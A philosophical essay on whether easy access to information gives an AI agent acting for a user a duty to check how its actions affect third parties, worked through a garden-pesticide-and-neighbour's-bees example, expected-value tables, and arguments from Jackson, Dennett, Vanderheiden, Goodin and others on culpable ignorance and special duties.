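# Cheap information about third parties and an AI agent's duty to inquire

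## How ignorance of strangers can justify favouring a principal

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, by doing things such as buying, writing or booking. Many of its actions also affect people who gave it no instructions, called third parties or strangers. Partiality means giving one person's interests more attention or weight than the equal interests of others. Philosophers have defended it on several grounds, including promises, affection, shared history and knowledge. The argument from knowledge is that people usually know what would help those close to them but can only guess how their actions affect anyone else, so they do more good by attending to the people they know. This argument was developed for humans, who are slow to find out about strangers, whereas an AI agent can often do so in seconds.

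Suppose a user asks an agent to order the cheapest effective pesticide for a garden. The cheapest product kills bees, while another that costs $15 more would control the same pests without harming them. A neighbour may keep bees. The agent could check a public register of local hives in seconds, though the user hasn't asked it to. If it places the order without checking, it does what it knows the user wants but exposes the neighbour to a risk of unknown size.

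### Jackson's argument from probable results

The best-known modern statement of the knowledge-based ground is the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). It defends consequentialism, the view that the results of acts determine which acts are right. Consequentialists usually count everyone's good equally, which has led some of them to hard conclusions. In 1793, William Godwin held that a rescuer at a fire should save Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, and leave a chambermaid to die, even if she were the rescuer's own mother (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Impartiality*, 2002). Critics such as Bernard Williams replied that a morality with so little room for one's own people must be mistaken. Jackson still counts everyone's good equally, but he bases his answer on what a person can foresee.

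Jackson starts from the idea that a moral theory should guide action. A theory that tells people to do whatever will in fact turn out best doesn't help them choose, because they may be unable to tell which act that is. Jackson writes that a guide to action must "in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's ...", a line that *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes while criticising him. When we act, we "must perforce use what is available to us at the ...", and we cannot use what an all-knowing being would have known.

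His most famous case concerns a doctor, Jill, and her patient John. In the philosopher Fred Feldman's retelling, Jill has three treatments to choose from. One is sure to cure John but has uncomfortable side effects. Of the other two, one would cure him with no side effects and one would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She therefore knows for certain that the safe treatment is not the best of the three, and still she ought to prescribe it. (Philosophers now speak of "Jackson cases", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also finds the structure in work by Donald Regan from 1980 and Derek Parfit from 2011.)

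The rule behind the verdict is to maximise expected value. For each act, multiply the value of every possible result by its probability and add up the products:

EV(act) = Σ P(result, given the act) × V(result)

If a perfect cure is worth 100, a cure with side effects 90 and death −1,000, the safe treatment has an expected value of 90. Each of the other two has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450. Jackson uses a second version of the case to argue that Jill should weigh how bad each possible outcome would be as well as how likely it is. One drug has a 90% chance of curing the patient and a 10% chance of killing him, while the other has a 50% chance of curing him and does no harm. Jill should prescribe the second drug, even though the first is more likely to give the best result.

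Differences in the probability of success can justify partiality. Suppose a father could spend a free Saturday teaching his daughter to swim or trying to help a child across town whom he has never met. He knows his daughter well enough to be 90% sure of giving her a benefit worth 10. The other child might gain 12, but he knows so little about that child that he puts his chance of success at 50%. The expected values are 9 and 6, so he ought to help his daughter, even though both children count equally and the stranger had more to gain. Jackson thinks many choices in life are like this. People predict results better when their acts affect a small, familiar group, so someone trying to do the most good will concentrate on such a group and form close relationships within it.

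Jackson also uses the example of policing a football crowd. A superintendent could let officers roam and help wherever they judge best, or could give each officer a sector. Sectors are likely to work better because officers get to know the people in front of them, and because they don't all run to the same scuffle and leave the rest of the crowd unwatched. Only the first advantage depends on officers' ignorance of the rest of the crowd. The second comes from dividing the work and would remain even if every officer had perfect information, an idea central to Robert Goodin's model of special duties as general duties shared out among particular people.

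Henry Sidgwick made the point about knowledge much earlier. In *The Methods of Ethics* he observed that most people have too little power and knowledge to do much good for more than a very small number of others, and he took this by itself as a reason for their benevolence to be correspondingly narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, he also argued that natural affection is people's main counterweight to self-love, and that people come to expect help from those close to them and suffer when they don't get it. Easier access to information does not affect either of these two further arguments.

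The claim that people help best where they know most is empirical, and there was reason to doubt it before anyone built an AI agent. A donor in a rich country may know nothing about the family that receives a bed net, but the aid agency knows enough, and the money may well do more good there than at home. Peter Singer's argument that the well-off should give much more to distant people in need relies on such agencies. In effect, donors pay them for knowledge about strangers, and when the price is low, Jackson's reasoning favours the strangers.

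The argument also applies somewhat loosely to principals. Jackson and Sidgwick had friends and family in mind, people one has known for years, whereas an agent may know its user only from one line of text. The agent does have the real advantage of knowing what the user has just asked for. The user can also correct it if it has misunderstood, which the neighbour, unaware of the order, cannot do. So the agent knows more about the user than about the neighbour, but the gap is much smaller than the one between a parent's knowledge of a daughter and of a child across town, and a single search might close most of it.

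### The argument from cheap information

The challenge to the agent that orders the pesticide without looking can be put in four steps.

1. If an agent knows how an act would help its principal and does not know how the act would affect strangers, its ignorance supports favouring the principal.
2. Ignorance gives this support only while the agent cannot reasonably remove it.
3. An AI agent can often remove it quickly and at very little cost.
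4. So in those cases an AI agent's ignorance of strangers does not support favouring its principal.

Jackson's argument supplies the opening premise. The premise that ignorance supports favouring a principal only while it lasts fits the way consequentialists derive special duties. *Special Obligations* explains that, on their account, a person's reason to look after intimates comes from a more general duty to do good, together with facts about that person's position and knowledge. If those facts change, so does the reason, and someone who turns out to be better placed, in power and knowledge, to help strangers ought to help them instead. Whether the argument can rely so heavily on the word "reasonably" is a separate question, since even a very easy search takes some effort and there is no end of people to search for.

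The claim about AI agents is true of some facts but not others. A register can show that there are two hives behind the fence, but not whether losing them would ruin the neighbour or mildly annoy her, or whether she would gladly close them for a day if someone warned her before spraying. What we know about a friend is mostly of this second kind. Easy lookup therefore removes part of the advantage Jackson had in mind, and how large a part depends on the decision. For example, in choosing between two bottles of pesticide, the presence of hives is most of what matters.

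The conclusion is also narrow, because it removes only one justification for favouring the principal. Michael Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, imagines a father who believes that a stranger would gain slightly more from $100 but still gives the money to his child. If the father acts well, partiality can be justified without ignorance. The conclusion also does not require the agent to buy the more expensive product. If the register shows no hives for miles, the agent can place the cheaper order with better justification than it had before checking.

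### Ignorance as justification and ignorance as excuse

People say "I didn't know" either to justify what they did or to excuse it. They are offering a justification if they mean that they did the right thing given what they knew, and an excuse if they concede that they did something wrong but ask others not to blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines an excuse as a consideration that blocks blame for a wrong act. Jill has a justification for prescribing the safe treatment, so she owes John no apology for the side effects.

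In the encyclopedia's example of this excuse, John, an employee at a fitness centre, presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. The act was wrong, in the sense that it hurt Mary for no good reason, but John's mistake about the button seems to excuse him from blame.

Justification and excuse are easy to confuse, and Jackson's argument may encourage the confusion. Heydari Fard reads it as assuming that wrong acts and blameworthy acts are the same acts, which she notes is open to dispute. If they were the same, anyone who did what was right given the evidence would be blameless and would need no excuse. She denies that choosing rationally is enough to make someone blameless. In her counterexample, a woman whose watch has vanished from her office relies on national crime figures to suspect the one Black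 person among six strangers. Heydari Fard accepts that the inference is rational in the decision theorist's narrow sense but holds that the woman is still blameworthy. This concedes too much, since a national crime rate is very weak evidence about who took a watch from a particular office. Still, the case illustrates how people tend to know strangers through statistics about groups. Someone who could easily have learned about the individual has a weaker claim to have acted rightly by relying on the statistic.

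Easily obtained information affects justification and excuse differently. It affects justification by adding an option. Without the register, the agent in the pesticide case can only choose between the cheap product and the more expensive one. With the register, it can check whether the neighbour keeps bees before choosing. To see how much this can matter, suppose that there is a 5% chance that the neighbour keeps bees, that the cheap product would then cost her $200 in dead colonies, and that a dollar lost by the neighbour counts the same as a dollar lost by the user.

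| What the agent does | Expected loss, user and neighbour together |
|---|---|
| Orders the cheap product without looking | 5% × $200 = $10.00 |
| Orders the dearer product without looking | $15.00 |
| Checks the register, then orders the dearer product only if there are hives | 5% × $15 = $0.75, plus the cost of checking |

If there were no register, the agent ought to order the cheap product, and it would be favouring its user with a clear justification even though the neighbour's losses count in full. Once the register exists, the same order is the wrong choice unless checking costs more than $9.25, the difference between $10.00 and $0.75. That difference is the value of the information: how much better the expected result is when the agent can learn the fact before choosing. (The figures assume that the register is complete and up to date. A patchy one would be worth less.)

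The agent has the same beliefs about the neighbour in both situations, and Jackson's principle that people must act on what is available to them at the time applies to both. When the agent chooses, the register's contents are not yet available to it, but its belief that the register exists and takes seconds to check is. That belief is enough to make ordering without checking the worse option. The principle doesn't require a calculation before every purchase. Jackson allows that "sometimes you ought not to go through any mental process at all", so long as the act fits what one believes. A standing habit of checking the register before buying pesticide would satisfy him.

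Excuses work differently because they depend on how the ignorance came about. Suppose a sign above John's button reads "Caution: activates treadmill" and he didn't read it. He is still acting on a mistake, but the mistake is now his own fault, and most philosophers, though not all, hold that culpable ignorance of this kind does not fully excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a benighting act, meaning an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant when they later act. Failing to read the sign is one example, and an assistant's failure to check a register that takes seconds to read before ordering pesticide may be another.

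The difference matters in practice for AI agents. We can say that an agent chose wrongly, because a better option was open to it, without taking a position on whether software can deserve blame. Someone who thinks it absurd to blame a shopping program can still agree that it should have checked for hives. Calling the agent's ignorance culpable does require such a position, and which position is correct depends on which theory of blame is right.

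### Kinds of ignorance

An assistant is factually ignorant if it does not know that there are hives next door. It is morally ignorant if it knows about the hives, and knows that the spray will kill the bees, but does not see the neighbour's loss as any reason to choose differently. The argument from cheap information concerns factual ignorance, because checking a register can correct a false belief about hives but does not help someone who would see no reason to act on the entry.

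Factual ignorance also differs according to whether the person suspects it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, described people who wish not to know something so that they have an excuse for doing wrong, or so that knowledge won't hold them back. This is traditionally called affected ignorance, where "affected" means sought after. An assistant shows it by suspecting that there are hives next door and avoiding the register so that the cheap order can go ahead. Aquinas distinguished this from neglect, in which a person fails to learn what they could and should have learned but doesn't wish to remain ignorant. Later Catholic moral theology held that neglect can lessen guilt, while affected ignorance can increase it. Ignorance that no reasonable effort would have removed, which theologians call invincible, excuses completely.

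Deep ignorance, a more recent term, means not knowing a fact and not knowing that there is anything to check. An assistant that has never considered that garden spray might reach a neighbour's bees is deeply ignorant of the hives. This is not the same as invincible ignorance, because a minute spent reading the product label might have raised the question.

Affected ignorance doesn't help the agent in the pesticide case, either as a justification or as an excuse. The agent has some estimate of the risk and knows a quick way to check, so ordering without checking is the worse choice by its own estimate, and its deliberate ignorance is a poor excuse. Deep ignorance is a much harder case for the argument. On Heydari Fard's reading, the probabilities in Jackson's sum are the ones the agent actually holds, whether or not it ought to hold them. If the agent never considers bees, it assigns no probability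 to harming them. Checking the register then has no expected gain, and the cheap order comes out ahead in the sum however quick the check is.

A defender of the argument could answer by using the probabilities that the evidence supports instead of the agent's actual probabilities. If the product page has a warning about bees, the agent has evidence of a risk even if it gave the warning no weight, so checking is again the better choice. If nothing in the evidence hints at a risk, the agent was justified in placing the order, and any fault must lie in whatever earlier kept it from seeing that there was a question.

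## The case that cheap information makes ignorance of strangers culpable

In *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1986) argued that people can no longer behave decently while knowing only about the places they live in. Earlier generations could, because they had few means of finding out how their actions affected people far away, and little power to affect them. Theirs was "a virtue that depended on unavoidable ignorance". A driver backing out of a garage has always had to check that nobody is standing behind the car. The same driver can now also find out what the car does to the air, the rain and the economies of other countries, and Dennett thought that under traditional ethics each such opportunity to know becomes an obligation to know.

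Dennett described this as a burden and doubted that anyone could carry it. Vanderheiden (2015), in *The Obligation to Know*, starts from Dennett's essay but is more willing to accept the burden. He agrees that nobody can respond to every appeal, but holds that people may not deal with the volume by refusing to listen. Others can reasonably expect a certain level of knowledge from someone who is about to act, and anyone who falls below that level has a duty to learn what they are missing. When facts about distant people become easy to find, the expected level rises, so some ignorance that was once excusable no longer is.

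Jackson treats ignorance of strangers as a given that the person choosing works around, while in Dennett's history it depends on the technology of the period. A justification that rests on such ignorance can therefore lapse when someone else builds a better way to look things up, even if the person relying on it has not changed.

### Samuel's potatoes

The philosopher Gwen Bradford invented a shopper called Samuel, who buys vegetables without knowing that horribly exploited labourers harvested them, or that rising sales will make their treatment harsher. *How Much Should a Person Know?* (Hartford, 2019) moves Samuel to South Africa under apartheid. Potato farmers around the town of Bethal relied on prison labour, in conditions so brutal that some prisoners died. Higher demand for potatoes gave the authorities more reason to charge people under the pass laws, since each conviction added an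 unpaid labourer. Few shoppers knew this until 1959, when a potato boycott drew wide press coverage. Most of us would excuse Samuel for buying Bethal potatoes in 1958, but not for buying them in 1960, even if he still hadn't heard about the labour.

Samuel is deeply ignorant in both years and does not suspect there is anything to check. If the verdict on him still changes, a duty to inquire cannot depend only on what a person already suspects. Pongiglione (2021) draws this conclusion from the case in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, arguing that once the facts about Bethal were public, people could fairly expect even a shopper with no suspicions to have learned some of them.

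Suppose a newspaper archive had held a report on the farms in 1958. Samuel would have needed a day in a library to find it, and nobody thinks he must do that before buying potatoes. An AI agent shopping for him, with the archive online, would have needed one query. If ease of access separates Samuel's position in 1958 from his position in 1960, the agent is already in the 1960 position in 1958.

The comparison is incomplete because the boycott both made the facts easy to find and alerted people that there was something to find. An online archive can be searched in seconds, but someone has to think of searching it first. A defender of the duty can reply that when checking takes so little effort, an agent can do it routinely, even without a suspicion, for instance by looking up every unfamiliar supplier. No human shopper could keep that up, but the reply seems right for software.

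### What makes the duty stronger or weaker

Nicholas Rescher, on whose work Vanderheiden relies, ties culpable ignorance to the cost and availability of information. On Rescher's account, a person is culpably ignorant if the information was available and they made too little effort to get it. Availability depends partly on who needs the information. Hartford points out that we would judge Samuel differently if he could not read, if he lived under a regime that controlled all news, or if the facts were in a database with a ruinous membership fee.

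Pongiglione makes the same point with an odder example, borrowed from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero. Clint has two switches for his kitchen light, and through some obscure chain of causes the eastern one gives a person in New York a heart attack. If the inventor wrote this down in a notebook and locked it in a safe, Clint cannot be at fault for not knowing. Pongiglione also excuses him if the warning is in a manual he owns but cannot read because it is in Japanese. An AI agent could translate the page in a second or two, so it would be excused only in the case of the safe.

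The moral stakes also matter. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) holds that the more is at stake morally, the more an agent has to do to get its beliefs right. He describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs are machines that feel no pain. The dogsitter regularly rolls a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail to save a few steps. Magazines on his coffee table explain in detail that dogs feel pain, and he could phone a friend who studied animal psychology. He has thought of checking but hasn't bothered. Guerrero thinks he is culpable on any plausible account. Guerrero contrasts him with a president who consults every relevant expert on a bill, deliberates for as long as she can, signs it, and turns out to be wrong for reasons no one could have foreseen. Far more is at stake in her decision, but her effort matched the stakes, so she is blameless.

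Bradford argues that the effort a person owes is in proportion to the harm their ignorance might do. For very serious harm, almost no amount of effort is too much to ask. Bradford doesn't accept difficulty as an excuse in itself, because a lazy person finds many things difficult. When the possible harm is minor, other goods can outweigh the duty to inquire, including "the good of living as the author of one's life". Someone who researched every purchase would have no time left to live that way.

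An AI agent running an errand gives up no personal time to search. The burdens of searching fall mostly on its user, who may face a delay, a small computing charge, or perhaps a question that interrupts their work. If those burdens amount to a few cents, under Bradford's rule the agent should check even when the possible harm is modest, such as the loss of two hundred dollars' worth of bees. Hartford objects that people often cannot tell what is at stake until they have looked, so they cannot know how much looking they owe. That is a serious difficulty for Samuel, who might lose a week to research, but it is less serious for an agent deciding whether to spend three seconds, because the agent needs only a very rough idea of the stakes.

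Pongiglione thinks this emphasis on effort is in the wrong place. She puts the quality of the existing information ahead of it, since the most conscientious person will fail to learn the truth if what is available is bad enough. She names four things that affect quality:

- how much misinformation surrounds the facts
- whether a person can easily reach an expert
- how hard it is to find reliable sources and tell them from unreliable ones
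- how widely people in the person's own society know the facts

Her examples show how much these vary by topic. A parent who hears that the measles vaccine causes autism can ask a paediatrician. Someone who wants a phone made without exploited labour will find newspaper accusations, then promises from the manufacturer, and no obvious person to ask. Italians who wanted the truth about immigration had to find it among a lot of slanted reporting, and in surveys Italians estimated that over 40% of immigrants were unemployed when the true figure was a little under 15%. Californians in the 1980s heard a lot about the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and a boycott in San Francisco in 1987 persuaded McDonald's to stop using foam cups made with those chemicals. Ignorance was harder to excuse in California than in countries where the subject hardly came up.

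Pongiglione allows no excuse, even for the deeply ignorant, when information does well on all four counts, but she accepts that people can be blameless when it does badly on all of them. For most topics, which lie in between, she judges people by their effort.

I think she is right to put quality first, and this limits how far the argument applies to AI agents. A register of hives that beekeepers keep up to date is good information, and an agent that ignores it has little excuse. But an agent could read a thousand articles about the phone factories in a minute and find only the same accusations and the same promises, because nobody has carried out an inspection. It may be better than a hurried shopper at spotting that forty of the articles copy one press release, but reading faster won't tell it what an inspection would have found.

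Her standard for the cases in between applies less well to AI agents. She asks each person to make the greatest effort they can, given their free time and lack of expertise. This is lenient towards a busy parent but would be far too strict for an AI agent, which could run ten thousand searches before a trivial purchase. Bradford's standard, which makes effort proportionate to the possible harm, gives agents a more sensible limit.

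### Why organisations must know more than individuals

Vanderheiden adds a distinction between what individuals must know and what collectives must know. His main example is climate change. Governments fund climate research, employ scientists and can call on national academies for advice. He argues that no government could plead ignorance after 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report, which governments had commissioned two years earlier. Other philosophers, including Simon Caney and Derek Bell, discuss this cut-off in terms of what persons could be expected to know, which Vanderheiden calls a kind of category mistake. Not all reasonable private citizens read a technical report for policymakers in the year it came out, and those who did had no power over national emissions.

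Vanderheiden finds a still stricter standard for firms in Talbot Page's work on toxic chemicals. A company that releases a new chemical risks the health of its workers, its customers and the public. Page argued that it should pay for any damage, whether or not it could have known of the danger, partly because this gives it a reason to find out. On Vanderheiden's reading, such a company has a duty to learn what its own tests could discover and to hold the chemical back until they show it to be safe, so it cannot defend itself by saying that nobody knew of the danger.

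Vanderheiden gives four reasons for holding collectives to a higher standard: they can process more information, their roles include watching for threats, more depends on their decisions, and they have more power to change the outcome. Only the first clearly applies to an AI agent. A shopping agent's role doesn't include watching for threats to the neighbourhood's bees, and it can affect them only by choosing between two bottles.

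With the figures used earlier, one unchecked order of the cheap pesticide carries an expected loss of only $10 for the neighbour, but if the same model places a million such orders, the expected loss is $10 million. Routine checking would reduce the combined loss to users and neighbours to about $750,000 plus the cost of the checks. No user makes a decision of that size, but the company that builds or deploys the agent does when it decides whether the agent will check. That company is the kind of collective Vanderheiden has in mind. It can find out once which products endanger neighbours and build the check into every order. His argument therefore applies more naturally to the company than to the agent.

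### Which human limits an AI agent escapes

Dennett returned to the subject later that year in a lecture, *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986). He imagined a philosophy department that has to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country and receives long dossiers from 250,000 applicants. The department has all the information it needs, but reading it all would stop the teaching and use up the fund. When Dennett asked his colleagues what they would do, they tended to suggest making a first cut by some crude measure such as grades, holding a lottery among the remaining applicants, and reading the last 50 or 100 files properly. This will almost certainly miss the best candidate. Dennett thought all real decisions under time pressure, including moral ones, are like this.

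If each dossier runs to 20,000 words, the pile comes to five billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 114 years to finish it. A language model that cost a dollar per million words would read it for $5,000, and many copies working at once could finish quickly. The lottery would then be hard to defend, as would the excuse that the reader was tired by file 900, although models can also miss a crucial line in a long document.

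Reading faster would not remove the other obstacles in Dennett's lecture. Someone still has to decide what counts as promise, and reading five billion words does not settle that. Someone also has to decide which options to consider, since life rarely offers a choice between two labelled alternatives. And some facts are hard to evaluate however well we know them. Dennett asked whether the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was, on the whole, a good or a bad thing to have happened, and thought nobody could yet tell.

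He also observed that each of us hears "a thousand cries for help" every day, along with information on how to respond. An AI agent could have enough attention to read them all, but it could not answer them all with one user's money and other limited resources, so it would still have to choose among them.

I don't see how the ability to find something out could by itself create a duty to do so. Philosophers widely accept that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to learn what they cannot learn, but the converse is false. A woman who can lip-read across a restaurant has no duty to follow the conversations at other tables, and she has good reason to look away. Privacy will count against some of an AI agent's searches too. Easy access to information removes an excuse for not knowing, but an agent needs an excuse only if it already had some reason to know.

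Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, finds that reason in harm to others. She discusses ignorance that protects people from facing their own privileges, such as white Americans' ignorance of why Black Americans are on average so much poorer. She holds people culpable for such ignorance, even if they have never considered the question, when the facts are "ordinarily and easily knowable" and they benefit at other people's expense. She notes that anyone with an internet connection can find basic figures on the racial wealth gap in 15 minutes. The requirement that people benefit also limits the duty. White South Africans should know how they still profit from apartheid, but they don't benefit in the same way from the treatment of Indigenous people in Canada, so their ignorance of it is not culpable on the same ground.

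Freedman is writing about large and lasting injustices between social groups, but the pesticide order has a similar structure on a tiny scale. The user saves $15, the neighbour bears the risk, and a quick search would reveal it. This gives the argument from cheap information a firmer basis than capacity alone. It also makes the argument less sweeping than Dennett's thousand cries would suggest, because most of those cries come from people the listener could help but has not harmed. Anyone who believes in a strong duty to aid strangers will think an agent should look for these people as well, but those who believe mainly in a duty not to injure strangers will want it to check for hives and see no reason for it to find out whether the neighbour needs help with the rent.

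### Whether the duty is moral or intellectual

Gideon Rosen calls duties to look around, reflect and seek advice "procedural epistemic obligations". He regards them as moral duties, although "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief. In the definition that Pongiglione quotes, they require people to inform themselves about "matters that might bear on the permissibility of your conduct". Hartford's example is Bob, whose factory releases waste near a town. Bob ought to investigate what the waste does to the people there because it is wrong to poison them. On this view, the duty to inquire derives from the duty not to harm. Hartford notes that Holly Smith has argued for this position in more detail. Smith also distinguishes this duty from a purely intellectual duty to acquire true beliefs or gather as much evidence as possible, which could hold even if nothing moral depended on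 the answer.

Many epistemologists deny that there is any intellectual duty of this kind. Evidentialists hold, in Freedman's summary, that our one epistemic duty is to believe what the evidence we already have supports. We have no epistemic duty to open an inquiry, or to gather more evidence when what we have is inconclusive. Richard Feldman, a leading evidentialist (and not the Feldman who retold Jackson's case), treats the decision to collect more evidence as a practical matter. If an agent thinks there is a 5% chance of hives next door and its evidence supports that figure, then on this view it has met its epistemic duty, though it may still have acted wrongly by placing the order.

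Other epistemologists do recognise norms for seeking evidence. Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 for an epistemic duty to seek more evidence about every proposition of which one is not certain. This duty would require the agent to check the register, but it would equally require it to find out the neighbour's shoe size. Under Jane Friedman's more selective norms of inquiry, someone who wants to settle a question ought to take the steps needed to settle it, even if that means ignoring other things she could learn, as a person counting the windows of a skyscraper has to ignore the crowd below. But these norms apply to people who are already pursuing a question, so an agent that never wonders about bees doesn't violate them.

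Mona Simion defends the intellectual duty that comes closest to covering the pesticide case. She argues that people ought to take up evidence that is easily available to them, and that failing to do so is a malfunction of their capacity to know. How far this duty extends depends on what "available" means. A warning on the product page in front of the agent surely qualifies, but it is less clear that an entry in a register does, because the agent would have to think of the register, find it and search it.

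The case for culpable ignorance does not depend on settling this dispute, because evidentialists can accept a moral duty to inquire while denying an epistemic one. A moral duty also better explains why a greater possible harm calls for a more careful search, and why the neighbour whose bees died is the person entitled to complain about the unchecked order. If the failure to check were only an error in reasoning, she would have no special standing to complain. But a moral duty to inquire can be no stronger than the duty to strangers on which it rests, so anyone who thinks that strangers' losses count for little will also see little need to find out about them.

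### Why the duty covers only facts that could change the decision

A duty that exists to help an agent fulfill another duty applies only when it can help. Suppose an agent has a duty to inquire into some fact because doing so will help it avoid harming people. Inquiry can help only by changing what the agent does. If the same acts are permissible whatever the agent finds, no finding could prevent a wrong act, so the duty not to harm gives the agent no reason to inquire.

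The pesticide case shows this numerically when we vary how much more the bee-safe product costs, while keeping the 5% chance of hives and the $200 loss if the cheap product kills the bees.

| Extra cost of the bee-safe product | Better choice without checking | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Bee-safe | $0 |
| $2 | Bee-safe | $1.90 |
| $15 | Cheap | $9.25 |
| $250 | Cheap | $0 |

When the two products cost the same, the agent should buy the bee-safe one and doesn't need to know about the hives. When the bee-safe product costs $250 more, the extra cost exceeds the value of the bees, so a policy of minimising the total loss favours the cheaper product with or without hives. The register can change the choice only when the price difference is between these extremes. These results depend on adding up everyone's losses. If the agent may not destroy a neighbour's property to save money,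 the hives matter in the $250 case too, because the agent would have to warn her or decline the order. Which facts an agent must look into therefore depends partly on what it owes to strangers.

This restriction excludes most of what an agent could find out. Bob needs to know about his waste but, as Hartford says, needn't know anything about the Mexican-American War. Vanderheiden expects only people who serve food to know the dietary rules of local religious minorities, because only they could do harm by getting them wrong. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, likewise rejects a duty to question all one's beliefs as poor advice, and says that the duties of inquiry philosophers have proposed are ways of complying with other duties.

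The test concerns what the agent may do, which can differ from what it would do. Guerrero says that someone acts *from* ignorance only if knowing the truth would have led them to act differently. An agent set to buy the cheapest product regardless would place the same order after reading the register, so it acts in ignorance of the hives but not from ignorance. That hardly relieves it of the duty to check, because the register entry could still make the order wrong. Its disposition to ignore the entry is a second fault.

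The restriction is hard to apply because an agent has to do so before it knows the answer, and sometimes before it knows what to ask. Licon (2025) avoids this problem in *You Oughta Know* by discussing only people who already have a suspicion. In one example, Erica loves her designer heels and avoids news about the sweatshop that made them because she expects that the facts would make her stop buying. Licon argues that she is obliged to find out because she can, and because she knows that the knowledge would move her to act better. Her ignorance is affected ignorance, like that of an agent that suspects there are hives and avoids checking the register.

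Vanderheiden goes further. Someone who pours poison down a drain without knowing that it will reach a lake also doesn't know that there is a reason to ask about the harm. He therefore wants people to make reasonable efforts to learn facts that might matter before they can tell whether they do, since otherwise the most ignorant people would owe the least. This instruction is vague and tiring for human beings, but an AI agent could follow it by asking before each purchase who besides the user might be affected, and how. For garden pesticide, the answer would include bees, ponds and pets, and the agent could check each one quickly. Buying potatoes would affect the people who grew, packed and transported them, on farms the agent has never heard of, and there is no obvious end to what it could check. Hartford's objection that a duty to know demands too much starts from lists like this.

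## The case that loyalty to a principal survives full information

An agent that knew how its actions affected everyone could not cite ignorance as a reason for favouring its user, but it might still be right to do so. People often put their own family first even when they know exactly what a stranger stands to gain, and few of us think this is wrong.

Michael Smith's example of Bloggs, the father with $100, isolates this point. Bloggs believes that the stranger would gain slightly more from the money than his child would, and that the two gifts would otherwise have the same consequences. He still gives the money to his child. *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* describes this choice as unsurprising, since it shows only that Bloggs, like most of us, cares more about his child than about strangers.

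Jackson's explanation relies on a father being surer of helping his own child than someone else's. Smith rules this out by stipulating that Bloggs is equally sure about both gifts. If his child would gain 10 and the stranger 11, Jackson's sum is higher for the gift to the stranger. Smith also makes the side effects equal, including any effect on the child's trust in his father, so Bloggs can't appeal to those either. So if Bloggs may give the money to his child, the reason is something other than ignorance.

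A strict consequentialist can answer that Bloggs may not. Perhaps we approve of him out of habit, because real fathers usually know more about their own children. It also matters how much more the stranger would benefit. If he needed the $100 for lifesaving medicine and the child wanted a game, most people would stop siding with Bloggs. At most, then, the example supports a preference for one's own that outweighs small differences in benefit but not large ones.

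Some philosophers ground this preference in the relationship. *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (Abizadeh and Gilabert, 2006) examines Samuel Scheffler's view that certain relationships are valuable in themselves and give rise to "underived" special responsibilities, meaning ones that do not come from a more general duty. This view suits a parent and child much better than an AI agent and its user, since the agent may know the user from a single request and keep no memory of her afterwards.

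Ownership is a better basis for an agent's loyalty. Bloggs owns the $100, so he would do nothing wrong by giving it to the stranger. An agent holding $100 of its user's money does not have that freedom, because the user handed it over for a purpose. Giving it to someone needier would be misuse, however accurately the agent understood the need. An agent is therefore less free than a father to be generous to strangers, and learning more about them does not make it freer.

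### Goodin's division of general duties

People who count everyone's good equally cannot treat family ties or property as basic moral facts, so they need a different reason for loyalty to survive full information. Goodin (1988) offers one in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, where he asks why a government should look after its own citizens first. He argues that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that special duties divide these among particular people. He calls special duties "distributed general duties" and his account the assigned responsibility model.

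Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. None is obviously closer, a better swimmer, or related to the person in the water. If they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty to rescue the swimmer falls on her. The people who hired her probably chose her because she swims well, but her responsibility comes from the appointment, not her ability. The others should leave the rescue to her unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent. If she is merely mediocre, replacing her should wait until whoever runs the beach reviews the appointment.

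A user similarly appoints an agent when she gives it a task. An agent that later finds someone it could help more is like a lifeguard who notices that the next beach looks more dangerous. The lifeguard may well be right, but the swimmers at her own beach went into the water because she was there.

Goodin gives several reasons why dividing duties often works better than making everyone responsible for everything. People become good at what they specialise in. The information needed to help someone well is "lumpy", in that a doctor has to know a good deal about a patient before any of it is much use, and nobody can keep track of that much about many patients at once. Some processes, such as trials and perhaps a child's upbringing, also assume that each person has a champion. Hospital patients therefore do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally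 among all the patients. Two further reasons fit his examples, though he does not list them separately. Assigning a particular helper gives people someone to hold answerable when things go wrong, and help they can plan around.

Cheap information weakens some of these reasons and leaves others alone.

| Reason for giving each person a particular helper | Depends on costly information? | Force for an agent that can learn about anyone |
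|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know many cases well | Yes | Weak where records contain the facts that matter |
| Helpers specialise | Partly | Weak between copies of one model, which share the same skills |
| Helpers would collide or duplicate work | No | Strong |
| Someone must be answerable | No | Strong |
| People need help they can rely on | No | Strong |
| Each side needs an advocate | No | Strong only where the other side has one too |

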